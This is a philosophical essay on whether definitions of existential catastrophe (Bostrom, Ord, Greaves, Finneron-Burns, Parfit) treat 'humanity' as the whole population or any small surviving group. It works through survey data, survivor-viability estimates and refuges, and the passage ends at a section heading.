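# Who Counts as Humanity in Definitions of Existential Risk: Everyone or a Small Elite

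## The main definitions of existential catastrophe and what they mean by humanity

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or destroys most of the value its future could have had. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. People who study nuclear war, engineered diseases, climate change and artificial intelligence have since used it to separate dangers to the whole human future from disasters that people could recover from. The usual examples are human extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can overthrow.

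Most of the definitions refer to humanity, or to something in its place, but seldom specify how many people that involves. Suppose that ten thousand people are healthy, rich and free, and very likely to stay so, while everyone else, some eight billion people, is dead. In a variant of the case, the others are alive but have no say over anything that matters. The ten thousand are about one person in every 800,000. Has humanity suffered an existential catastrophe?

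If only an elite of ten thousand people thrives, whether that is a catastrophe for humanity depends on how one reads "humanity." On the majority reading, the word means the broad human population, so the outcome is a catastrophe whatever the elite does next. On the inclusive reading, any surviving group of humans or their descendants, however small, continues humanity, so whether the outcome is a catastrophe depends on what that group does with the future. Hardly any author has explicitly chosen between the two readings, so one mostly has to infer the choice from the wording and examples.

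### Bostrom's two definitions

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) describes any risk by its scope, intensity and probability. Scope is "the size of the group of people that are at risk", and intensity is how badly each of them would fare. The paper classifies risks by combining scope and intensity. A stolen car is a personal risk that one can endure, while a fatal crash is a personal risk that is "terminal". A recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. A thinning ozone layer is global and endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. A terminal outcome either kills people or cripples them irreversibly, so that they lose most of their chance of living the sort of life they aspire to.

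So far the scheme concerns how many people are in danger, and "global" means all of humankind and its successors. Taken literally, a disaster that spares ten thousand people is not global. The grid has no cell for "nearly everyone", and it would be perverse to call eight billion deaths "local". But the formal definition that follows the grid doesn't mention numbers of people. It defines an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In most cases the grid and the definition pick out the same events. They differ when a few people do well and the rest do not, because nearly everyone is then a victim, yet intelligent life goes on and may keep its potential.

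Bostrom's examples suggest that he cared about potential. He sorted existential disasters into bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", a stage beyond present human limits), shrieks (posthumanity arrives, but as a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable) and whimpers (a posthuman civilisation slowly loses the things we value). Among the shrieks is a world government formed by a small group that controls the first superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The world would then reflect the idiosyncratic values of a few owners or designers. Bostrom made the verdict depend on what those values are rather than on the size of the group, so the example supports the majority reading less clearly than it first appears to.

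One passage in the 2002 paper suggests the opposite. Bostrom suggested that a desirable posthuman world might be one that contains as many as possible of the people alive today, since many of them very much want not to die. If so, even a smooth transition that took eighty years would be an existential disaster, because almost everyone now living would be dead before it happened, barring a breakthrough in life extension or widespread freezing of the dead for later revival. On that understanding of "desirable", the ten-thousand case is a catastrophe straight away. Bostrom did not adopt this understanding. He remarked that the "if" in the argument raises a deep problem about value, which he did not try to resolve.

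Eleven years later, Bostrom (2013) revised the wording and the grid in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens Earth-originating intelligent life with "premature extinction", or with a permanent and drastic loss of its potential for "desirable future development". The word "premature" allows for the fact that everything ends eventually, and "desirable" makes explicit a value judgement that was already implicit in "potential".

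The change to the grid matters more here. Scope now has five grades: personal, local, global, trans-generational (many generations) and pan-generational (all, or almost all, future generations). "Global" is now looser and covers the entire human population "or a large part thereof", which is the closest either paper comes to a rule about numbers. But existential risks are now those of pan-generational, rather than global, scope and "crushing" severity, meaning death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. If the ten thousand have children and their line flourishes for a million years, the disaster crushes only one generation, so it is global and crushing but not existential. The answer could be different if the others survive without power. If their subjection makes their lives drastically worse and passes to their children, the disaster crushes most people in every later generation,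 and one has to decide again whether it crushes "humanity" when it spares one person in 800,000.

Bostrom wrote "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than *Homo sapiens* because he saw no grounds for thinking that the biological concept of a species tracks what we have reason to value. If our descendants evolved or altered themselves until they could no longer interbreed with present humans, he argued, this might be a very good thing, and permanently ruling out any such change might itself be a catastrophe. "Intelligent" here means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. The argument is about what kind of beings may carry on the future, and it sets no minimum number of them. The grammar suggests that there is no minimum, because "life" is a mass noun and life survives if any of it does.

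Bostrom says little in this paper about the number of people alive today, partly because he assumed for simplicity that the value of lives adds up, and that a life of given length and quality is worth the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. This is in effect the total view, on which an outcome is as good as the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, it has room for at least $10^{16}$ human lives of normal length. Eight billion is less than a millionth of that. For a future with space settlement and minds running on computers, his figure was $10^{52}$ lives. The death of nearly everyone now alive would be a tiny loss compared with these totals, provided that somebody survived to bring about the future lives. On these assumptions, the inclusive reading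 follows almost automatically. Bostrom noted that one could relax them, and he listed inequality among the parameters still in dispute in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different people in them.

### Expected value and potential

In a short technical report, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, both then at Oxford, considered a different problem, how to treat catastrophes that people might escape. They began with the simplest definition: an existential catastrophe is an event that "causes the end of existence of our descendants". Their counterexample was a totalitarian regime that controls the Earth for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. The eruption ends our descendants' existence, but the worst of the damage came earlier, when the regime became permanent. Bostrom's definition handles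 this case well, since the potential for desirable development was lost when the regime arrived.

Their other example is a regime that leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. If humanity later recovers, it is odd to call the regime an existential catastrophe, because the loss was not permanent. But it also seems wrong not to call it one, since it is exactly the sort of event one wants to avoid. They argued that this problem arises because potential is a matter of degree. They therefore proposed that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. To calculate the expected value of the future, one multiplies the value of each possible future by its probability and adds up the results. Under this definition, the regime's arrival is one existential catastrophe, and losing the last hope of escape would be another. An escape would be a large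 gain in expected value, which they called an "existential eucatastrophe".

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's final definition has no term for humanity. It drops "Earth-originating intelligent life" and "our descendants" and refers instead to "value", which covers whatever we care about. The fate of the many can therefore matter only as part of that value. Cotton-Barratt and Ord did not discuss how many people must share in a good outcome. Even their simple definition is less clear on this than it looks. In the ten-thousand case, "our descendants" continue to exist if the phrase means the human line as a whole, but almost no reader of the definition would have surviving descendants.

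*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020), a book for general readers that later authors quote alongside Bostrom, returns to the idea of potential. It defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning what humanity, or whatever descends from it, could still achieve over its whole future. Losing this potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". These futures may be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a dystopia in which civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form.

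Ord added an explanation of the word "humanity", which *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a forum post for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes at length. He focused on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons, so without them the push towards what is best or just would vanish from the world. If humans give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" includes them too. Our potential is what humanity can achieve "through the combined actions of each and every human".

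That phrase comes closer than anything else in these definitions to the majority reading, though it may not come very close. It concerns what people can do together, but leaves open who benefits and who the humans are. After the catastrophe, "each and every human" could mean ten thousand people, whose descendants might achieve over a billion years most of what eight billion could have started on. Losing almost everyone alive now would destroy humanity's potential by definition only if we also assume that this potential belongs to them and that nobody else can inherit it.

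Others have also widened the concept. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford, stated in an FAQ quoted in an Alignment Forum wiki entry that "humanity" does not mean the biological species. If humans merged with intelligent machines or replaced themselves with them, the institute said, this would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, though it might be one if the new beings had far worse lives. Convergence Analysis preferred to speak of humanity or its "descendants", because a new intelligent species might evolve on Earth after humans died out, and its fortunes would not be part of humanity's future. These sensible changes settle which species count and how they must be related to us, but not whether ten thousand people are enough to count as humanity.

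Limiting humanity to *Homo sapiens* also doesn't require that many people survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment. It defines extinction as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*, so ten thousand survivors, or even ten, would prevent it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, still uses Bostrom's 2013 definition and adds that human extinction is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for existential catastrophe. One of its examples is a future of almost no value in which a superintelligent AI preserves *Homo sapiens* the way people conserve giant pandas.

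### Greaves's test

Hilary Greaves gives the most careful treatment in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), a working paper later published in the philosophy journal *The Monist*. She examines four approaches (premature extinction, lost value, lost expected value and lost potential) and revises them to fix their problems.

Greaves began with the extinction of the human species and revised that definition in three ways. She specified premature extinction, because the heat death of the universe will end humanity in any case. She replaced "human species" with intelligent and sentient life, because a successor species or an artificial one might be just as valuable. She also specified Earth-originating life, wherever it now lives, because people might leave the Earth and do well elsewhere. The result is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life, and Greaves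 held that "humanity" in a definition of existential catastrophe is generally shorthand for life of that kind. "Sentient" is her addition to Bostrom's phrase. In a footnote she came closer to the underlying aim, which is to have large numbers of beings with high welfare throughout the long future. This aim depends on the number of future beings, so ten thousand people would satisfy it if they multiplied, but presumably not if their number never grew.

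Defining existential catastrophe as extinction is too narrow, however. It omits a nuclear war that permanently leaves a much smaller population living at subsistence level, and a permanent dictatorship under which most future people have very low welfare. Greaves therefore defined an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. If "bad" refers to how things actually turn out, this means the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Helping somebody across the road would then be an existential catastrophe if it changed which people met and had children, and this unforeseeably led to a totalitarian takeover a century later. Greaves did not think this was enough to reject the definition, but it moved her towards one based on expected value, which depends on what was likely at the time.

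Her test fits in one line. An event $C$ is an existential catastrophe if

$$E[V,p] - E[V,p_C] > \alpha\,\bigl(E[V,p] - E[V,p_X]\bigr)$$

Here $V$ is the value of a possible future, $p$ is the set of probabilities that the present evidence supports, and $E[V,p]$ is the expected value of the future on those probabilities. $p_C$ is the same set of probabilities adjusted to the supposition that $C$ happens, so the left-hand side is the expected value that would be lost if $C$ happened. $X$ is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. The bracket on the right is the expected value that would be lost through extinction, which is how Greaves measures the value of humanity's future. $\alpha$ is a large fraction. She suggested 90% and thought 50% reasonable too, but was content to leave it vague because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

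Suppose, using invented numbers, that the expected value of the future is 100 as things stand and 0 after painless extinction, and let $C$ be the event that leaves only the ten thousand. On the total view, whether $C$ is an existential catastrophe depends on their prospects. If they are likely to grow into a large and happy civilisation, so that the future is still worth 80, then $C$ removes 20 and is not an existential catastrophe at either value of $\alpha$. If the future is worth 30, $C$ removes 70 and is an existential catastrophe at 50% but not at 90%. If the group will never grow, $C$ removes nearly all of the 100 and is an existential catastrophe at both values.

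If $V$ instead measures only the welfare of people already alive, painless extinction takes away the rest of eight billion lives. $C$ takes away the rest of all but ten thousand of them, so the loss is more than 99.99% of the loss from extinction, even if the survivors' lives become fifty times as good as they would have been. $C$ is then an existential catastrophe at both the 50% and 90% thresholds. The result has changed even though the event, the inequality and the meaning of "humanity" are the same as before. Greaves pointed out in general terms that extinction may not be enormously bad on some views of this kind, and a standard based on it would then stop picking out very large catastrophes. She left open what should replace that standard.

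Much of the rest of Greaves's paper concerns $p_C$. The obvious way to adjust the probabilities is conditioning, which means asking what one should believe on learning that $C$ has occurred. Greaves raised a problem for this with a case she called Secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for the vast majority. People still hope to overthrow it, but AI has made the regime permanent, and only the inner core knows. If the public one day discovers the truth, conditioning on that discovery sharply lowers expected value. The discovery would therefore count as an existential catastrophe itself, though it only informs people of one that has already happened. Greaves preferred counterfactual imaging, which involves asking what would be the case if $C$ were to happen and adjusting the probabilities only for the effects of $C$. Discovering the lock-in does not cause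 it, so the discovery no longer counts as an existential catastrophe, but the takeover still does. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had meant objective probabilities. Greaves also considered these but inclined towards probabilities based on evidence because they involve fewer complications.

She then considered three meanings of "potential" and settled on expected value. If potential meant the value of the best future still possible, a dictatorship that left a 1% chance of escape would destroy none of it, because the best possible future would be as good as before. If it meant how well things would go if humanity followed the best course open to it, the definition would leave out many catastrophes that are catastrophes because humanity will not follow that course. In her view, definitions like those of Bostrom and Ord, properly understood, are therefore equivalent to one stated directly in terms of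 expected value.

She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the "permanent loss" of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. The word "permanent" excludes an unrealistic case in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people in this century, tortures them all, and dies, after which life returns to normal. The loss of value could be as great as that of extinction, but it is brief. In the ten-thousand case, the loss from eight billion deaths is also brief if the survivors' civilisation recovers fully.

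### Finneron-Burns on the word itself

Greaves treated "humanity" as an abbreviation that needs only to be spelled out. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns thinks much of the disagreement is over the word itself. In *'Humanity'*, another paper for *The Monist*, she argued that people include what they value about humans in their idea of humanity, and she distinguished several senses of the word.

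In the plainest sense, humanity is all living human beings, and it becomes extinct when the last one dies. This definition is easy to apply, but she doubted that most people really hold it. She compared asking how many people make up humanity to asking how many grains of sand make a heap or how many trees make a forest, and she took the lack of a clear answer as further evidence that this sense is not much use. She also described three cases in which humans still exist but many would say that humanity is over: a remnant too small to rebuild, a virus that removes people's ability to reason, and a world in which every person lives wretchedly.

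Such cases suggest that humanity is a set of abilities and achievements, such as reason, science and art, together with flourishing. Finneron-Burns found versions of this view in several authors, including Bostrom and Ord, and pointed out that it allows humanity to continue without any humans. Human minds copied into computers could carry on our science and music, and might enjoy longer and less painful lives than ours. Bostrom and Ord can accept this, but Finneron-Burns could not, and she settled on a combined definition under which humanity is human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, she argued that it matters to us that our own kind do the thinking and composing, because we feel kinship with them, even if it may not matter from a cosmic point of view. On her account, intelligent life without humans is no better than human extinction.

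Her verdict on the small remnant rests on its poor chances of flourishing or of continuing scientific and cultural progress, so it doesn't clearly support the majority reading. The ten thousand have human bodies, reason, culture and flourishing, so by her definition humanity has survived in them. She is stricter than Bostrom about species and about as lenient on numbers. In the powerless variant, the heap puzzle returns in another form, because her wretched world is one where *everyone* is wretched, and her definition sets no minimum proportion of people who must be flourishing for humanity to survive. She ends with a warning relevant to this case, that if humanity is separate from the individuals who make it up, what is good for humanity can conflict with what is good for them.

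### Survival, welfare, decisions and descent

Authors use "humanity" for several groups at once: those who must survive, those who must fare well, those who must decide, and those whose descendants count. Someone can consistently take the inclusive reading for one of these groups and the majority reading for another.

Nearly everyone counts any human survivors as humanity, so ten thousand people are enough to prevent extinction as Greaves or Sienicki and Sienicki understand it. The definitions leave more open about welfare. Bostrom's "desirable" and the $V$ in Greaves's inequality both depend on how welfare is valued, and the total view is only one way to value it. On that view, the distribution of welfare matters only where it changes the sum, so an enormous number of happy people later can outweigh any number of people who lose out now. Someone who gives independent weight to equality,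 or to people already alive, could keep the same definitions and reach a different verdict.

The majority reading is most natural when the question is who decides. For Sienicki and Sienicki, permanent disempowerment happens when humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, even if people survive and prosper. If only ten thousand people kept that influence, it would be strange to tell the other eight billion that humanity had kept it. Ord's picture of humanity as a single agent with a potential to fulfil does not help much here. In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, Maheshwari objected that a group agent needs a procedure for making decisions as a group, and that humanity as a whole seems to lack one. Awkwardly, ten thousand people under one government would have such a procedure, and so would make a better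 group agent than eight billion do. Bostrom appealed to the majority when arguing for preventing existential catastrophes, though not when defining them. He thought it plausible that most of the world's population, after reasonable deliberation, would favour policies to reduce the risk.

Under the majority reading, whether humanity is thriving depends on the date at which we assess it, because the elite's descendants can become the broad human population. Ten thousand people whose numbers grow by 1% a year become eight billion in under fourteen centuries. By then the broad population is thriving, and everyone in it descends from the elite. In the variant where the majority survives without power, there are two lines of descent, and the larger one may never regain any power.

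## A few survivors after nearly everyone has died

Suppose that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic kills almost everyone, and that some thousands of people survive because they lived somewhere remote or could afford a good shelter. They have food for a few years but no working economy, and nobody knows whether they will have living descendants in a century. Growth of 1% a year is a lot to expect of them. On the majority reading, the existential catastrophe has already happened, but on the inclusive reading that depends on what the survivors can still do, and so on practical matters such as inbreeding, seed stocks and scrap metal.

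### Parfit's comparison

The British philosopher Derek Parfit set the terms of this discussion in the last pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes, recounted in a New York Review of Books essay on Ord's book: world peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Hardly anyone would dispute that each is worse than the one before. Parfit guessed that most people would consider the loss of the first 99% greater than the loss of the last 1%, but he thought the loss of the last 1% was "very much greater".

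This would be absurd if only people now alive mattered, since the first 99% is about 7.9 billion people and the last 1% is 80 million. Parfit's reason was the people who would have come later. Our species is about 300,000 years old and civilisation a few thousand, but humanity's future could last millions or billions of years, and killing the last 1% would remove all of it. Parfit expected agreement from people who care about the total of human happiness. He also expected it from a second group, whose view Finneron-Burns quotes at length. They think the mere sum of happiness has little value and care most about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just worldwide community. The highest achievements in these areas presumably lie ahead. Neither argument depends on who the surviving 1% are.

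Parfit's comparison is closely related to Greaves's test. If losing the last 1% is worse than losing the first 99%, then the 99% war destroys less than half of what extinction would, so it is not an existential catastrophe at her 50% threshold. Anyone who thinks the first 99% is the greater loss has to conclude that the war is one. (Greaves measures against painless extinction, which makes the threshold slightly easier to reach.) However, Parfit's war leaves 80 million survivors. Ten thousand survivors would have much poorer prospects, so his conclusion doesn't automatically apply to them.

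It also depends on how much future there is to lose. In Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023), each century of human life has the same value $v$, and each century carries the same risk $r$ of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

$$V = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four times as much as one century. At 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand centuries. Thorstad used the formula to argue that people who think the risk is high should value reducing it less, but it also applies to Parfit's survivors. Suppose that they need four centuries to rebuild, that nothing of value happens in the meantime, and that the risk stays at 20% per century throughout. The war then removes 59% of the future's expected value, which makes it an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold even if survivors who last four centuries are certain to rebuild.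 At a risk of 0.1%, the same delay removes less than half of one per cent. Parfit's ranking therefore depends on a long and fairly safe future as well as on some people surviving. People who think the present risk is very high can still expect such a future if they assume that the danger will pass within a few centuries, but Thorstad finds that assumption poorly supported.

### What people say when asked

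Parfit's guess about other people was right, at least about how they answer without prompting. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of his comparison to 1,251 British adults. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the deaths in the middle outcome from 99% to 80%, to make recovery more believable. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst were then asked whether the difference was greater between no deaths and 80% or between 80% and 100%. In the version without prompting, 213 of 257 people gave the expected ranking, and only 50 of those 213 agreed with Parfit that the second difference was greater.

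The researchers randomly assigned the other participants to four altered versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people. In another, it left people alive but unable to have children. A third added a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived, and none if nobody did. In the fourth, if anyone survived, the population would return to its original size and humanity would go on to a very long and happy future. Schubert and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with 855 people in the United States, and ran the plain and happy-future versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of the participants who gave the expected ranking, the table shows the share who judged the difference between 80% and 100% to be greater.

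| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | not run | not run |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | not run | not run |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not run | not run |
| Long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

All the altered versions significantly raised the share in both public samples, except for sterility, whose effect narrowly missed significance in the American sample. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people mostly think of the immediate victims and forget the long term. In both samples, participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to agree with Parfit. The researchers took this as a hint that more careful thought might persuade others, though it is only a correlation.

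The experiments provide only limited evidence about who counts as humanity. The version with the largest effect stipulates that the population recovers fully, which a small group of survivors cannot count on. The reminder and the happy future both describe humanity as continuing if some people survive, so participants received the inclusive reading along with the question. A catastrophe that kills 80% also leaves 1.6 billion people, far more than a small elite. The plain version does show that about three in four of the British respondents, and slightly more of the Americans, considered the deaths of 80% more than half as bad as extinction.

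The American and student replications come from the same paper. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, a partly overlapping team, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), later repeated only the simpler question of whether extinction would be bad, and did not ask anyone to compare it with near-extinction. Between 66% and 70% of their American and Chinese samples said it would be bad, compared with 78% of Americans in 2019.

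### Whether the survivors could rebuild

A species' minimum viable population is the smallest number of individuals with enough genetic diversity for the species to survive. Luisa Rodriguez estimated in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* that the minimum for humans is 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. By that estimate, 10,000 survivors would be at least ten times the minimum. Even a smaller group than the minimum might survive. Rodriguez noted that today's ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago, though they have high rates of several inherited diseases.

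Rodriguez thought a catastrophe that killed 90% of people and caused a nuclear winter would be very unlikely to lead to extinction within about a generation. She thought extinction in that time was still fairly unlikely if 99.99% of people died, leaving 800,000 survivors. Her best guess was that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, which puts a group of 10,000 near the bottom of the range. That guess did not account for a ruined climate or wrecked infrastructure.

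Much of her optimism about larger numbers rests on the survivors being scattered. Suppose that eight million people live in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is only about 1 in 3,000. A single shelter of 10,000 people with the same odds would have a 99% chance of dying out. A well-stocked shelter should do far better, but one epidemic or feud could still kill everyone in it.

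Rodriguez estimated in a separate draft that survivors who last would have a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovering technological civilisation. She started from the 200,000 to 300,000 years that our species took to build one the first time, and argued that books, machines and remembered skills would make the second attempt much quicker. Her best guess was that recovery would take 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic guess was 1,000 to 33,000 years. She then estimated the chance that a natural disaster would wipe people out before they recovered, using an annual risk of 1 in 870,000.

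The calculation assumes that survivors will industrialise given enough time. She defended this at some length, but the evidence is uneven. People invented farming independently in several places, but industry took off only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, and historians disagree about how much luck was involved. She published the draft over two years after writing it and warned that parts were probably wrong. By then she considered permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

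Taken at face value, Rodriguez's figures put the case of ten thousand survivors close to Greaves's 50% threshold. If the survivors have slightly less than an even chance of avoiding extinction, and will almost certainly rebuild if they do, the war has destroyed slightly more than half of the future's expected value on the total view. That makes it an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% threshold. The exact figure doesn't deserve much weight, but it does show how far apart the readings are, since on the majority reading the war is clearly an existential catastrophe without any of these estimates.

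Even if survivors rebuild their technology, their population may not recover. The forum post *Irrecoverable collapse* traces the assumption that it would back to Parfit. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden examined this assumption in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025), using three economic models of fertility. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population, so survivors with more land each have larger families until the population recovers. In the second model, social norms fix family size, so a population that has halved stays at half of what it would have been. In the third, named after the economists Robert Barro and Gary Becker, a shortage of workers raises wages, so parents give up more income when they spend time on children, which can reduce the population further. If a disaster destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion,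 the population doesn't rebound in any of the three models, because each survivor is as well off as before.

If ten thousand survivors never closed the gap, the war would be an existential catastrophe on the total view at either of Greaves's thresholds. But the Malthusian model is probably the best guide to a band of subsistence farmers with a continent to themselves, since economists set it aside for modern societies largely because industry lifted the old limits on food. The model is less reliable for a group that keeps its machines and modern preference for small families.

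A different reason for pessimism is that we have already used up the easiest resources. In Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, a pseudonymous writer argues that each civilisation burns the accessible fossil fuels and scatters metals and phosphorus, so the next one has to work harder for the same progress. The argument is mainly about what happens after recovery. A civilisation that has regained industry also regains weapons that can destroy it, and has to avoid using them until it has settled other stars, which is Arepo's standard for flourishing. Its chance of doing so is

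$$p = (1-r)^{Nf}$$

where $r$ is the annual risk of collapse, $N$ is the number of years that the dangerous period would last with today's resources, and $f$ is the factor by which scarcity lengthens it. With a risk of 0.1% a year and a dangerous period of 120 years, of which we have already survived 80, our own chance is 96%. The next civilisation's chance is 84% if $f$ is 1.4, 62% if $f$ is 4, and 15% if $f$ is 16. Measured against our 96%, a collapse destroys about an eighth, a third or five-sixths of the chance of flourishing. With a risk of 0.3% and a period of 155 years, an $f$ of 4 is enough to destroy four-fifths of it.

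So under the resource argument, a survivable collapse can be an existential catastrophe, but only if $f$ is fairly large, and Arepo admits that $f$ is hard to estimate even to within orders of magnitude. Part of the loss is unrelated to resources. Even with $f$ at 1, the second civilisation has a worse chance than ours, because it has to live through the 80 dangerous years that we have already survived. Rodriguez and the researcher Carl Shulman have suggested that survivors might find progress easier than we did, since we have left so much refined material behind. Arepo replies that this supply would not be renewed, and that much of the metal will have corroded within perhaps 500 years. Rodriguez's best guess for how long recovery would take extends well beyond that.

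A forum reader of *Fruit picking as an existential risk* thought scarce resources were a reason to expect difficulty during recovery rather than after it. Arepo conceded that the essay's parable, about a civilisation that climbs ever higher to pick its apples, fits recovery better. If so, scarcity could also lower Rodriguez's 97% estimate.

### When bare survival is not enough

Most of these estimates concern survivors who might rebuild. Finneron-Burns considers some who can't, in a case she calls Last Man Standing. A catastrophe leaves so few people, perhaps one man and one woman, that they can never restore the population, though they can feed themselves and have children. The species is not extinct, and someone who simply adds up welfare would prefer this outcome to extinction if the survivors' lives are worth living. Finneron-Burns suspects that most of us would instead ask what the point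 was, and she doubts that people who work to reduce existential risk would be comforted to hear that a few happy people had survived.

Finneron-Burns quotes Bostrom's remark that a future in which "a small human population ekes out a miserable existence" would be an existential catastrophe. The survivors in her own case need not be miserable, but their potential is gone too. Even if its members are content, a remnant that never grows or rebuilds has lost nearly everything the inclusive reading was meant to protect.

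The verdict is the same on the majority reading, but the date of the existential catastrophe can differ. On the majority reading, the catastrophe is the war. On the inclusive reading, it may be the war, if the war left almost no hope, or a failed harvest forty years later that ends a recovery that had been going well.

### Refuges and private bunkers

The choice of reading matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for a refuge. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson argued that for some kinds of disaster, including wars, most of the expected harm comes from rare events that kill most people on Earth, so it may be worth building refuges from which a few could start again. A refuge might hold as few as a hundred people. They could not run an industrial economy and perhaps not even a farming one, so they might have to begin with hunting and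 gathering. Hanson therefore suggested filling a refuge with real hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers and the tools they find useful.

Nick Beckstead was more doubtful about purpose-built refuges in *How Much Could Refuges Help Us Recover from a Global Catastrophe?* (2015). He argued that submarine crews, government bunkers and isolated peoples already serve some of the same purpose, and that a purpose-built refuge makes a difference only in the narrow range of disasters that would kill nearly everyone outside it and spare the people inside. Whole countries may also serve as refuges. According to The New York Review of Books, Ord thought New Zealand would probably come through a nuclear winter with most of its technology and institutions intact.

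An inexpensive refuge for a hundred people might prevent an existential catastrophe on the inclusive reading, but not on the majority reading, because the catastrophe would already have happened by the time anyone needed the refuge. The inclusive reading can also make enormous losses look acceptable. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone and had called for an international halt to its development, was asked on Twitter how many people could be allowed to die to prevent it. He answered that enough should survive to form a "viable reproductive population", and later deleted the post.

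The philosopher Émile Torres attacked this whole way of thinking in *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (Current Affairs, 2021). The essay begins with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had said climate change is not an existential risk unless it becomes runaway warming. Torres wrote that a cynic might suspect a very rich man of playing down a danger he would personally escape. Peter Thiel has a retreat in New Zealand, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, estimated that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had bought a bunker or some other "apocalypse insurance".

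Torres thought the deeper cause was longtermism, a moral outlook that gives great weight to the very distant future. In Torres's view, it appeals to the wealthy because it implies what they want to hear, that they need not worry too much about poverty or any disaster from which humanity could recover. As evidence, Torres quoted Bostrom's description of a recoverable collapse of global civilisation: "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind".

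Longtermists can reply that they value the survivors' descendants, who would matter just as much whoever their ancestors were. Parfit's argument gives no reason to favour billionaires, and the practical evidence is rather against doing so. Rodriguez counted between one and two billion subsistence farmers who already know how to live without modern supply systems. She also cited the Franklin expedition, whose fit and well-equipped explorers starved in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. Anyone building refuges for the sake of descendants would build several, far apart, each holding at least a few hundred people of mixed ages with useful skills. A bunker for one family protects that family but holds far fewer than the hundred people at the bottom of Rodriguez's range.

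On the total view, a refuge full of people who had bought their places would count for as much as one full of farmers, if both gave the same chance of a large and happy future. This is a better answer to the charge of favouritism than to the complaint about everyone outside the refuge, whose deaths still count for very little.

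## A few people outlive everyone else and build a flourishing civilisation

Suppose the people in the refuge cause the disaster. Ten thousand of them make a virus, vaccinate one another and release it. Or the virus comes from nature, and they keep the only vaccine while everyone else dies. Either way, they still have power stations, laboratories and libraries, so they can almost certainly rebuild. Their descendants fill the Earth again and live free and happy lives for as long as the planet can support them.

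The two readings differ more on this case than on any other. On the majority reading, an existential catastrophe takes place in the weeks when eight billion people die, while on the inclusive reading none takes place then or later. Bostrom's 2013 paper lists four classes of existential risk: human extinction; permanent stagnation, in which humanity never gets close to the most advanced technology it could feasibly have; flawed realisation, in which it reaches that technology in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed"; and subsequent ruination, in which it reaches that technology with good prospects and then loses them. The descendants of the ten thousand avoid all four, unless a civilisation can be dismally flawed merely because of how it began.

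### Working the numbers

Bostrom's lowest figure for the future, $10^{16}$ lives, is a billion people times a billion years, divided by a hundred years per life. Eight billion deaths are 0.00008% of that.

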